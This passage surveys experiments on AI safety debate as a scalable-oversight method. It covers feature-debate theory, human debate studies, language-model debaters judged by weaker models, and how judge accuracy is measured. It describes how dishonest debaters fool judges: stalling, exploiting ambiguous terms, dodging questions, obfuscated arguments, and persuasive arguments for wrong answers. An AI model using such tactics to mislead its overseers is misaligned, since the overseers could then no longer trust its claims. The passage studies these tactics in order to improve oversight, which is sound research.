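Kovařík and Carey generalised the digit game into feature debates, a model they could analyse mathematically. A list of features describes the world completely, as pixels describe an image, and the answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of those features. Each debater gives an answer and then reveals N features, one at a time. The judge knows how common each combination of features is and updates correctly on what it sees, except that it ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing those features. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

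In this model, the debate reaches the correct answer whenever that answer depends on at most N features, because the honest debater can reveal all of them whatever the opponent does. But if the correct answer depends on N + 1 features, the debate's final answer can be as wrong as possible.

The parity question about eleven switches, described earlier, leaves the judge undecided. In other feature debates, the judge becomes confident of the wrong answer. Suppose the question is whether eleven switches are all on, each switch is equally likely to be on or off, and each debater can show five features. If all the switches are on, the honest debater shows five of them and the liar shows irrelevant features. Six switches remain unseen, so the judge puts the chance that all eleven are on at 1 in 64, and the liar wins. If one switch is off, the honest debater can win by showing it. With the same judge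 and optimal debaters, an experimenter will therefore measure high accuracy if most of the test questions have a switch off, and low accuracy if most have every switch on.

Liars can also stall. In another of Kovařík and Carey's examples, a liar reveals an unlikely problem with the true answer, and the honest debater has to spend a turn revealing an equally unlikely fix. If explaining away one problem takes several turns, the honest debater runs out of time.

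Kovařík and Carey conclude from the model that if swapping the order in which the debaters speak changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from finding the truth. The digit experiment fits this rule. With six pixels and a liar who had to name a digit, the honest debater won 90.4% of the games when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. When the liar didn't have to name one, the gap was wider (81.5% and 67.4%) and overall accuracy was lower. Experimenters can use this check even on questions whose answers they don't know.

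### Cat or dog, with people

Irving and colleagues also built a website for their single-pixel game about cats and dogs. The debaters can say anything and draw rectangles, and the judge sees the rectangles on a blank background.

In one example, Red truthfully says that the animal is a dog and marks a long, floppy ear. Blue marks part of the same ear and calls it a cat's pointed ear. Red replies that the cat's head would then have to be where there are bricks. Blue says that the ear is sticking out from behind the bricks. Red says that there would then be an edge inside a certain rectangle, but the rectangle is all one colour. Blue resigns. Each new lie has to fit the surrounding part of the picture, so the dispute shrinks until a single pixel could settle it. In informal play, the honest debater usually won. Irving and colleagues left formal experiments to future work.

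A judge can ruin the game by asking each player to name as many details of the picture as they can in 15 seconds. The honest player only has to describe what is there, while most people find it hard to invent a consistent picture that quickly. The judge can then pick the more fluent speaker without following the argument. An AI system might invent details as easily as it describes real ones, so the judge's accuracy would be weak evidence about debates between AI systems. Showing finished transcripts to a new judge hides pauses and tone of voice, but the new judge can still see which player listed more details. Irving and Askell were wary of running a full version of the game without a more careful design.

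These games also omit much of what makes ordinary language hard to judge. A revealed pixel is always genuine and has only one meaning. But when Irving and Askell tried an informal debate about theoretical computer science, the layperson believed the liar because of a misunderstanding of the question that the honest expert never noticed and so never corrected.

The games don't test the effect of prejudice either. The judge in a feature debate has no prejudices by definition, and few people care whether a hidden photograph shows a cat. In other settings, human judges are prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Irving and colleagues accept that somebody could believe debate works for questions about cats and dogs and still doubt that it works for moral questions.

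### Hidden texts and harder problems

All these games give the debaters information that the judge lacks. In 2018, AI systems were weaker than people at most tasks, so Irving and colleagues used debaters who knew more than the judge in place of debaters who could think better. The most common version of this information gap uses QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes a set-up in which both debaters read the text and argue for opposite answers, while the judge sees only the debate.

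*Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) relates this design to "sandwiching", testing whether a non-expert with AI help can match an expert. The non-expert is a judge who hasn't read the story, and the expert is someone who has. The stories are 5,000 to 8,000 words long, and the debaters can show the judge verified quotations. The design is convenient because a judge who guesses is right half the time, a reader's score shows how much better the judge could do, and two debaters who have read the story can usually both find the answer.

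The weakness of hiding the passage from the judge is that a debater may win by quoting the right sentence. The experiment then measures how well debate finds evidence, which may have little to do with whether a judge can follow reasoning too hard to do alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can see the passage.

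A supervisor of an advanced AI system will often have all the material, such as a complete program or proof, and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. This capability gap is closer to the intended use of debate, although real supervisors will usually also have read less than the AI system.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines the gap between the judge and the advisers by how often each is right without help. Its weaker condition requires the judge to be less accurate than the better of two advisers, and its stronger condition requires it to be less accurate than both. Gaps measured this way vary greatly. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of a set of visual logic puzzles and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. On programming problems, gpt-oss-120B solved 67.7% and its judge, gpt-oss-20B,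 solved 59%.

Solving problems and checking answers are different skills, however. Across the five pairs of models in that study, debate helped when the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge's ability to solve the problems didn't predict whether debate would help. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests measuring the gap between critic and judge on checking answers, since that is the judge's task.

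Capability gaps make it harder to separate the judge's failures from the debaters'. When a model that solves 62.5% of the puzzles is assigned the correct answer to one it can't solve, it may defend that answer badly, which will lower the judge's score. Programs and puzzles are also unusual because a computer can check their answers, which may not be possible for the questions where developers need debate.

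Evidence from such tasks came more slowly. Michael said in October 2024 that a group at DeepMind had found no benefit from debate on closed-book tests, which have no hidden text to quote. Dan Valentine, a co-author of a hidden-story experiment with language models, thought hidden information was a good set-up for the time being. Once GPT-5 came out, he wanted to see GPT-4 judge debates in which everyone had the same information. If debate didn't improve GPT-4's answers on tasks where GPT-5 was much better, he would count that as evidence against debate.

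Some experiments are hard to classify. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* hid no text from its human judges and had Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments. One question was whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s supported exploratory research or limited an existing market. The model is more capable than a layperson by many measures, but the judges mainly lacked facts that anyone could look up.

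### What to compare debate with

A judge who is right in 80% of debates may have been right just as often without them. The simplest comparison is to have the judge answer the same questions alone, which shows how much the judge already knew, including anything a language model judge learned in training. If accuracy is higher with debate, the debates helped, but the improvement could have come from reading an expert's arguments, whether or not anyone argued against them.

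Experimenters use consultancy to test whether having an opposing debater matters. A single adviser argues for an answer that the experimenters assign, which is correct half the time. A judge who always believes the adviser will be right 50% of the time. Michael mentions an AI judge that believed its adviser in about 90% of cases. If such a judge believed 95% of the advisers who were right and 85% of those who were wrong, its accuracy would be 55%. Almost any debate result would look good compared with 55%, so experimenters should also report how often the judge agreed with the adviser.

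Assigned consultancy also forces some advisers to defend answers they would never have given. Open consultancy avoids this by letting the adviser choose, but a judge who always agrees is then as accurate as the adviser. If the adviser is right 74% of the time, so is the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* therefore uses macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect answers and averages the two scores. The judge who always agrees gets about 85% on the correct answers and zero on the incorrect ones, an average of 42%.

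The same study tests the judge under four conditions. The judge first solves the problem alone, then assesses a proposed answer without any argument, then also reads the proposer's defence of it, and finally reads a critic's view as well. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the critic's contribution, and comparing the middle two isolates the effect of one-sided persuasion. But debate still differs from consultancy in having two speakers rather than one, so the study also tried consultancy with two independent advisers.

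Recording judges' answers before and after a debate shows how many people the debate corrected and how many it misled, which a separate group of unaided judges can't show. Irving and Askell asked judges in a questionnaire how confident they had been before reading. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also recorded each person's answer, and measured both answer and confidence before and after the debate.

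The human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debates and 57.6% afterwards. Judges in the consultancy condition went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The gain from debate is statistically significant, but the debate judges started below chance. Judges who forgot their first answers and guessed between the two options would also have improved, to about 50%. The result is therefore stronger evidence that debate moved people away from false beliefs than that they could recognise the truth.

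### How many judgments are enough

If a judge is right in 160 of 200 debates, the measured accuracy is 80%, but chance could have moved it by several points. The standard error is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 200, or about 2.8 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of plus or minus 5.5 points. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* had 507 human judges in five experiments, about a hundred in each, and each person judged one debate. With a hundred judges, the margin around an accuracy of 57.6% is almost 10 points, so the interval includes 50%.

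Comparing two conditions takes far more data. Suppose accuracy is really 80% in one format and 85% in another, and the experimenters want 80% power, meaning that they would detect the difference in four out of five such experiments. With the usual 5% threshold for significance, each format needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900 judgments.

Detecting a difference of 2.5 points would take about 3,800 judgments. Irving and Askell wanted judging a debate to take no more than 15 to 20 minutes. At that rate, 900 judgments would take people 225 to 300 hours, and 900 for each of the 60 combinations of judges, tasks and formats described earlier would take at least 13,500 hours.

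The calculation assumes that judgments are independent, which is false if questions or judges repeat. People who judge the same difficult question will tend to make the same mistake. If each question has m judgments and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number of judgments is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten judgments per question and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each format needs about 1,700 judgments. A judge who reads many debates causes the same problem, because a gullible judge can lower the score on all of them.

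Testing both formats on the same questions can reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose that only the better format gives the right verdict on 10% of the questions, only the other does on 5%, and they agree on the rest. About 470 questions are then enough, with one judgment per question in each format. Language models suit this design because the same model can judge both versions without remembering the first. A person who has read one debate about a question can't judge the second afresh, so the experimenters need two people for each question, and differences between them add noise to the comparison.

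## Using trained people as debaters

When *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* appeared in 2019, AI systems were far from able to debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play both debaters and the judge. Researchers on human-computer interaction do something similar when they have a hidden person simulate a machine that hasn't been built yet, although participants in a debate experiment know that they are dealing with people. Only the debaters are stand-ins, because the judge, whom the experiment is meant to study, would be human in the finished system too.

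People also remained the best available debaters for some years. Even after GPT-4 was available, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited competitive student debaters for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* because they wanted the strongest debaters possible.

### Getting people closer to optimal play

The obvious way to bring people closer to optimal play is to have them practice. Michael and colleagues told everyone the right answer after each debate and held regular meetings about the debates that had gone wrong. They hoped to get as close as was practical to an equilibrium between human players. But the same people took turns as debaters and judges, so the judges were learning too, whereas the definition of judge quality holds the judge fixed. The work also took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results.

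Experimenters can also keep the debaters who win most often, but identifying them takes many debates per person. A debater who wins half the time in the long run has about a 96% chance of winning 6 to 14 of 20 debates, so someone with 14 wins may be no better than someone with 6.

Paying for wins gives debaters a reason to find what persuades the judge. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid writers a bonus each time a judge chose the answer they had argued for. The writers earned about $21 an hour, including bonuses. The drawback is that the bonuses rewarded them for persuading a small pool of trial judges, not the 194 other people whose verdicts the study reports. Michael and colleagues instead paid by the hour and ranked people on leaderboards, which is cheaper but relies on debaters wanting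 to win.

A debater who is allowed to take back moves can abandon a losing line of argument and try another, much as the computer did in the digit game. Irving and Askell tried this in one debate to get the best possible transcript, and it took many hours. They forbade it in a later debate, mostly to save time.

### Experts in front of a layperson

The first of their expert debates to go wrong, mentioned earlier, was about whether two classes of problems, P and BPP, are probably equal. P contains the problems that a computer can solve reasonably fast, and BPP contains those it can solve reasonably fast if it can use random numbers and is allowed to be wrong occasionally. To hide any signs of lying, the debaters wrote nearly the whole transcript without input from the lay judge who sat with them. The judge misread the question and chose the liar. Formally this was the judge's mistake, but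 more contact with the debaters might have exposed the misreading.

In their second debate, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout. The topic was how fast a quantum computer can solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any setting of a circuit's inputs makes its output true. Blue, the honest debater, said the time needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, N. Red claimed a known algorithm needs only about N² steps. Each could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and everything else they wrote could be false.

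The judge asked what most of the technical terms meant and said which statements were unclear. When the dispute came down to a calculation, the judge asked Blue whether Red would be right about the whole question if the calculation worked, and Blue agreed. The judge and the people who later read the transcript all identified the honest debater.

Two debates on different questions can't show that the judge's questions made the difference. A judge who talks to a liar may also notice hesitation. Irving and Askell said that neither version of the second transcript should count as real data. The debaters also didn't play optimally. The debate went off on several tangents, and at one point Blue admitted that choosing the next move would mean having already worked through the calculation.

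### Physics puzzles and cross-examination

A team at OpenAI that included Irving then ran a longer series of debates in the second half of 2019. *Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how the team first planned to show finished transcripts to large numbers of online workers and compare their accuracy statistically. The workers rushed, so the team switched to more careful judges who could question the debaters. The debates still did not work reliably, even when very capable judges spent about an hour on them.

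Barnes and colleagues then replaced statistical comparisons with a target, which was for judges to find the right answer in more than 90% of debates, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. They reasoned that if the theory of debate is correct, honesty should have a large, systematic advantage. They looked for debates where it had no such advantage, worked out how the dishonest debater had won, and changed the rules.

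Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a good grasp of concepts but little mathematics. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. The team had trouble with a puzzle about slinkies because the debaters could see the answer on video but couldn't explain it.

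In free-form debates, dishonest debaters won by ignoring awkward questions, pretending not to understand them, or replying with questions of their own. Some also broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made only true statements within that framework. Honest debaters who spent the debate attacking such a framework did worse than those who presented a positive case.

Under the new rules, both debaters wrote their arguments at the same time, so neither could set the terms alone. Each argument consisted of two to four short claims. The debaters could then object to each other's claims, and one disputed objection became the subject of the next round. The rounds continued until the dispute was very narrow, and the winner of the last round won the debate.

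The narrowing exposed a problem with ambiguity. In a puzzle about an iceberg with an air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't show that the total does. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase at all. The dishonest debater could switch to whichever meaning supported the claim under attack. The honest debater had only 250 characters to explain the trick, and such explanations didn't work reliably.

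Barnes and colleagues introduced cross-examination to stop this. The honest debater asks a copy of the liar, taken from when the liar made the argument, whether "displacement" includes the air. The copy doesn't know which claim the honest debater will attack later, so it can't choose the more convenient meaning. If its answers are consistent, the honest debater attacks whichever claim they make false. If they conflict, the honest debater quotes the contradiction to the judge.

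Since people can't be copied, the team devised two substitutes. In the first, debaters go back and replay the debate whenever an answer surprises the questioner. This works only if both debaters play in good faith, and it could take exponentially long. In the second, which the team hadn't tried, each debater has a partner outside the room. The answering debater's partner reads the debate only up to the relevant point and answers the same question. If the questioner's partner can tell the two answers apart, the questioner's side wins the debate.

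Cross-examination seemed to help in several practical examples, but it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. For measuring judges, the series mainly shows that results depend heavily on the debate rules. If the rules don't let an honest debater force a liar to answer, the honest debater may lose even when the judge would have understood the answer.

### Hired writers and hurried readers

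The two experiments by Parrish and colleagues had many more judges but much shorter debates. Both used the QuALITY stories described earlier. In the single-turn experiment, 14 experienced writers each received answers to defend, about half of them wrong. For each answer, they wrote an argument of up to 500 characters and picked one to three short quotations. The experiment used only wrong answers that had misled most hurried readers or that most careful readers had named as the best wrong option, so that writers assigned a wrong answer had something plausible to defend.

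The judges had up to 90 seconds to look through the whole story. They saw it alone, with the quotations, or with both the quotations and the arguments. They were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the quotations but no arguments. The median judge took 54 seconds with the quotations and only 57 with both the quotations and the arguments, although two arguments could total 1,000 characters. Many judges probably skimmed the arguments or spent less time on the story.

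*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) added a reply to each argument. The judges were the better-performing half of a trial group of 32. They had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. The scoring at first made it worthwhile to answer if they were at least 60% sure, and later only if they were at least 75% sure. The table gives the percentages after the judges had seen both rounds.

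| Scoring and material | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% rule, quotations only | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| 60% rule, quotations and arguments | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 |
| 75% rule, quotations only | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
| 75% rule, quotations and arguments | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 |

When they didn't abstain, judges under the 60% rule were right 81% of the time without arguments and 78% with them, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Under the 75% rule, they were right 83% of the time with or without arguments.

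Both experiments tested whether arguments help a judge who can also search the story. The judges couldn't ask questions, and the debaters never had to defend their replies against a further attack. A debater who knows that the exchange is about to end risks less by lying, so longer debates might have gone differently.

### Student debaters and hidden stories

Michael and colleagues changed all three conditions. Their judges never saw the story, could question the debaters, and decided when to stop. Of the 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates from New York University's debate team (half the team, Michael said in *Empirical Progress on Debate*), six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument.

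The debates used questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time. The debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's, then took turns. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotation. Liars often needed longer to write, so the judge saw the openings only when both were ready.

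After each round, the judge stated how likely each answer was. A judge who continued the debate t times and finally gave the correct answer a probability of p scored log₂ p − 0.05t. This rule rewards judges for reporting what they believe and slightly penalizes each extra round. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave that debater's answer.

Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Consultants quoted more of the story, 5.8% on average against 3.5% in debates, so the amount of quoted text doesn't explain the difference in accuracy. The statistical evidence for that difference is thin, with a p-value of 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges. Consultancies also began only in June 2023, four months after the debates, and some of the participants had changed by then.

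Accuracy varied a lot between judges. The top two judged 36 debates between them and were right in all of them, and everyone in the top half scored at least 90%. Some of this is luck, because the judges were ranked by their results in these same debates. Judges may still differ a lot in skill, which the 84% average doesn't show.

### Whose mistake was it?

Michael and colleagues read every debate in which the judge was wrong and recorded what had happened. The table shows the most important categories, and a debate can fall into several of them.

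| Problem | Percentage of mistaken debates |
|---|---|
| Honest debater didn't use important evidence | 46 |
| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38 |
| Liar appealed to a false intuition of the judge's | 29 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25 |
| Honest debater didn't respond to the opponent | 21 |
| Judge misread the question | 17 |
| The question or its official answer was faulty | 13 |
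| Judge stopped immediately after changing sides | 8 |

These percentages describe only about 24 debates, so 46% is about 11 debates. Better use of the evidence would have left accuracy at 84% if it reversed none of those 11 verdicts, and raised it to about 92% if it reversed all of them. The higher figure is close to 92.5%, which Michael and colleagues considered the highest achievable accuracy because some of the official answers were doubtful.

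The categories overlap. Some of those 11 debates may also involve an inattentive judge. A better debater could also have prevented some of the judge's errors, because an optimal debater adapts to the particular judge, and one who knew that the judge tended to miss things would have repeated the clear argument. To find out which errors a better debater could have prevented, experimenters could put the missing evidence into the honest debater's speech, let the liar answer it, and show the revised debate to new judges.

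A third of the mistakes came from judges ending the debate too early, before the debaters could respond to the reasoning behind the verdict. In theory, a judge who was 90% sure should have accepted the penalty for another round if it would raise that to 92%. Michael and colleagues suspect that the effort of judging another round was a further deterrent, and suggest requiring one more round after the first or after the judge changes their mind. This would raise accuracy without better judges or debaters.

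The analysis covers only debates that the liars won, so it leaves out their failures, which are in the 130 or so debates where the judge was right. In terms of the bracket described earlier, the errors give a rough idea of how much a better honest debater could have gained against these liars, but not of how much a better liar could have gained against these honest debaters.

### When only one side is weak

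A weak liar makes the judge look better than it is, and a weak honest debater makes it look worse. In the example matrix, the judge's accuracy is 90% against the least effective lie but 72% under optimal play. The two kinds of weakness may cancel out, but weak liars are the more likely problem because people are reluctant to lie and may give up too easily when they do.

Choosing the right people and incentives can bring debaters closer to optimal play. Student debaters are used to arguing for positions they don't hold. In the two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues paid writers a higher bonus when a judge chose the wrong answer, because attacking a correct answer is harder. Their writers still did better when defending the truth. Two people rated a sample of the arguments and gave higher marks to those for correct answers, although the average for all arguments was above 7 out of 10.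 This gap may mean that the liars were weak, but it doesn't prove it. If the truth is easier to defend, the arguments for it should be better even when both sides play optimally. The raters also recorded whether a debater could have made a much more convincing argument from the story, which tests the debater's skill more directly.

Experimenters can also check how well people lie when nobody contradicts them. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, dishonest consultants, who had no opponent, fooled the judge 40% of the time, while dishonest debaters from the same group did so only 16% of the time. So the participants could lie convincingly, and the opponent probably accounts for much of the difference. But a lie that works unopposed may be the wrong one to tell in a debate, and the comparison doesn't show whether the participants had found the best lies for debating.

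Comparing individual liars is also informative. Suppose that liars win 16% of debates on average, but the best of them wins 35%, and does so again on fresh questions. The judge's accuracy is then 84% on average but 65% against the best liar, so the average is a poor guide to accuracy under optimal play. Michael and colleagues kept separate leaderboards for honest and dishonest debaters, which allow this comparison. Likewise, if the best honest debater regularly wins far more often than the rest, the average understates the judge's ability.

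If liars are still winning more often each month when the experiment ends, the judge's measured accuracy is probably higher than it would be under optimal play. A steady win rate doesn't show that the debaters have stopped improving, since both sides may be improving at the same pace. Experimenters can check by matching practised debaters on each side with new debaters on the other. If practice makes a large difference on either side, the debaters may have more to learn.

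None of these checks would reveal a strong lie that no participant has thought of. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that such lies may exist, and that the high accuracy they measured may partly reflect mistakes by the dishonest debaters. Those mistakes are hard to find in a transcript because a reader has to invent a different lie, then guess whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater could have answered it. Barnes and colleagues planned to use harder questions, outside attackers and a bounty to search directly for strong lies once their debates worked reliably. Michael and colleagues thought a thorough enough search might be practical only with AI systems that debate well.

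## Using language models of rising skill as debaters

Experimenters can make a language model a slightly better debater almost on demand, which they can't do with a student. They can switch to a larger model, or have the same model write several arguments and use the best one. This gives them a series of debaters of rising skill. They then measure the judge's accuracy with each debater and plot it against skill to see where the curve is heading. A curve that is still rising at the top of the range suggests that accuracy would be high under optimal play, and a falling curve suggests that it would be low.

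Early models were too weak for this. When Michael and colleagues replaced their students with GPT-4, debate stopped helping the judge. A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported much better results with the same kind of hidden stories and plotted the judge's accuracy against the debaters' skill.

### Making and rating the debaters

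Their main tool was best-of-N sampling, in which the debater writes N versions of its next argument. Another model, which hasn't read the story either, sees each version beside a stock reply from the opponent ("My answer is the best choice and my opponent is wrong"). The debater then uses the version that makes this model most confident in the debater's answer. In most of the experiments this model was also the judge, so best-of-N is a step towards a best response. The step is small because best-of-N can only choose among arguments that the debater would have written anyway.

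The simplest measure of skill is the win rate. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so two debaters argue each question twice, swapping sides, and the experimenters average the results. Elo ratings, which come from chess, summarise many such win rates in one number per debater. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Khan and colleagues gave Claude 2.1, writing one argument at a time, a rating of 0. GPT-4-Turbo, choosing the best of 16 arguments, had an average rating of 141 across three judges. The formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win 1 / (1 + 10^(−141/400)), or about 69%, of debates between them. A computer picks the ratings that bring these predictions as close as possible to the observed win rates.

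Developers can calculate skill ratings from win rates without an answer key, so they can measure skill even on questions that nobody can answer. But only the differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 100 to every rating wouldn't change the predicted win rates. Nobody knows what rating an optimal debater would have.

Experimenters who have an answer key can also give each model two ratings, one for defending correct answers and one for defending wrong ones. When a model debates a copy of itself, the judge's predicted accuracy depends only on the difference between these ratings. If the honest copy leads by 200 points, the judge should be right 76% of the time. If both copies improve by 100 points, the predicted accuracy stays at 76%. So accuracy rises with skill only if the honest side improves more than the dishonest side.

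### The rising curve on hidden stories

Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four models and rated them by having each debate four others on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 new questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Every model was more persuasive when it defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for the stronger debaters.

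The table shows the judges' accuracy when GPT-4-Turbo debated, choosing the best of 16 arguments. The model judge was also GPT-4-Turbo, and the human judges were 21 people selected for agreeing with each other and explaining their verdicts well.

| Judge | Without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

In consultancy, by contrast, the judge became less accurate as the advisers became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so selecting for persuasiveness improved their arguments for wrong answers more. In debate, where each side faced an opponent, the same selection favoured the honest side. This supports the theory of debate, although Khan and colleagues call the rise in judge accuracy with more persuasive debaters only "weak evidence"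 about optimal play.

Much of the rise probably comes from better quotations. Stronger debaters quoted more of the story accurately and at greater length. The judge was more accurate when it saw only the quotations than when it also saw the arguments, so the arguments helped the debaters who were lying.

The human judges' mistakes also suggest that quotations matter. Across debates and consultancies, 161 of their 953 verdicts were wrong. They were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates, so about 60 of the mistakes came from debates. In 67% of those, the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly. In 26% it hadn't properly answered its opponent, and in 25% the judge had been inattentive (a debate could have several faults). If better quotations had corrected every verdict in that 67%, judges would have been right in about 96% of debates.

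So the honest debaters had plenty of room to improve, but this kind of improvement has a limit. An honest debater who already quotes the most telling passage can't gain more from quoting, while a liar may still find better ways to misrepresent the story. Persuasiveness may also have levelled off at the top of the range, where choosing from 32 arguments made GPT-4-Turbo no more persuasive than choosing from 16, though this may be because Khan and colleagues also raised the randomness of the model's writing for the larger sample.

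### Weaker gains when nothing is hidden

Kenton and colleagues tested whether these results hold on other tasks. They used nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Three had a text that the judge couldn't see. Five had no hidden text and covered general knowledge, school mathematics, logic, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. The ninth had questions about images. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5. The table compares debate with the judge answering alone.

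| Judge | Hidden text | No hidden text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Only the two middle judges' results are very informative about supervising a stronger system, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself. Even on questions with hidden texts, every judge did better when it could read the text. In another disappointing result, Khan and colleagues found that debates between GPT-4 debaters didn't improve Claude 2's answers to general-knowledge questions.

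The curve was flatter too. Kenton and colleagues rated five debaters on their opening arguments alone. All five did better when defending the correct answer, but this lead didn't clearly grow with skill. It grew slightly on the tasks with hidden text and showed no clear trend on the others. The judge's accuracy rose with skill where there was hidden text and hardly changed elsewhere. Choosing the best of four arguments raised Gemini Pro 1.5's rating without significantly raising accuracy, which is what the Elo formula predicts when both sides improve equally. (Their formula divides by 500 instead of 400, so a lead of 100 points means a 61% win rate, not 64%, and the two sets of ratings aren't comparable.)

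Their analysis of wrong verdicts suggests why better debaters helped less. They read 24 debates without hidden text in which their strongest judge was wrong. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the liar's mistake. Only one of the 12 wrong verdicts resulted from poor debating by the honest side. An optimal debater might still have found an explanation that this judge could follow, but just knowing the answer better wouldn't have helped. In the 12 debates about misconceptions, six of the questions were ambiguous and the liar exploited this.

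A plot of judge accuracy against debater skill is harder to interpret when debaters choose their own answers. In open debate, Gemini Pro 1.5 chose correctly on 88% of the questions with hidden text, 84% of those without it and 71% of those with images. A judge who always agrees with the debater is as accurate as the debater, so the judge's accuracy in open debate will rise as models get better at answering questions, even if the judge gets no better at catching their mistakes. Plotting the judge's accuracy on only the questions where the debater chose wrongly is more informative.

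### Critics who know better than the judge

The models in these two studies are now old. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used much newer ones on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, and hid nothing from the judge. One copy of the stronger model defended its solution. Another copy, the critic, decided for itself whether the solution was right and argued for that view.

The table shows how much debate improved the judge's macro-F1 compared with open consultancy. The last two columns give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which a transcript review found that the judge had done its own checking.

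| Debaters | Judge | Gain (points) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Only the first three gains are statistically significant. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judges checked less than they did without a critic. Because both conditions were missing in the same two pairs, these results don't show which mattered more.

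*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same experiments, gives an example of each outcome. One problem was to find a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, but the proposed program checked only whether s was less than n. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. When the critic pointed out that a tree with three nodes can't have a sum of 3, because the minimum is 5, the judge checked this itself and rejected the program.

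In the other example, the critic correctly said that a program failed when n = 0, which was all the judge needed to reject it. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, incorrectly replied that the code handled this case separately and accepted the program.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps once the judge's capabilities are above some threshold, much as Irving and Askell conjectured about people. Five pairs are too few to locate such a threshold, and the number of problems the judge can solve is evidently not the capability that determines it.

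In the three successful pairs, the judge's score with a critic was within 3 points of the critic's own score, so a better critic would probably make these judges more accurate. But the critics argued for their own conclusions, and none was assigned to defend a wrong verdict. Their mistakes were accidental, whereas a dishonest debater would look for the errors that this judge is most likely to miss. The experiment therefore measures how well a judge uses honest advice from a better-informed model, and its scores could be well above what the judge would achieve if the debaters played optimally.

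The critics' honesty may also explain why the length of the debate made no difference. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the critic's first statement agreed with judges who saw the whole debate on 94% to 99% of verdicts. Replies could matter more against a liar, who has to defend a false claim once someone attacks it.

### How a rising curve can mislead

In other measurements, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how oversight scales with Elo in four games, including debate, and found this decline in all of them. Debate had the highest success rate of the four for a given Elo gap between the overseer and the system it oversaw.

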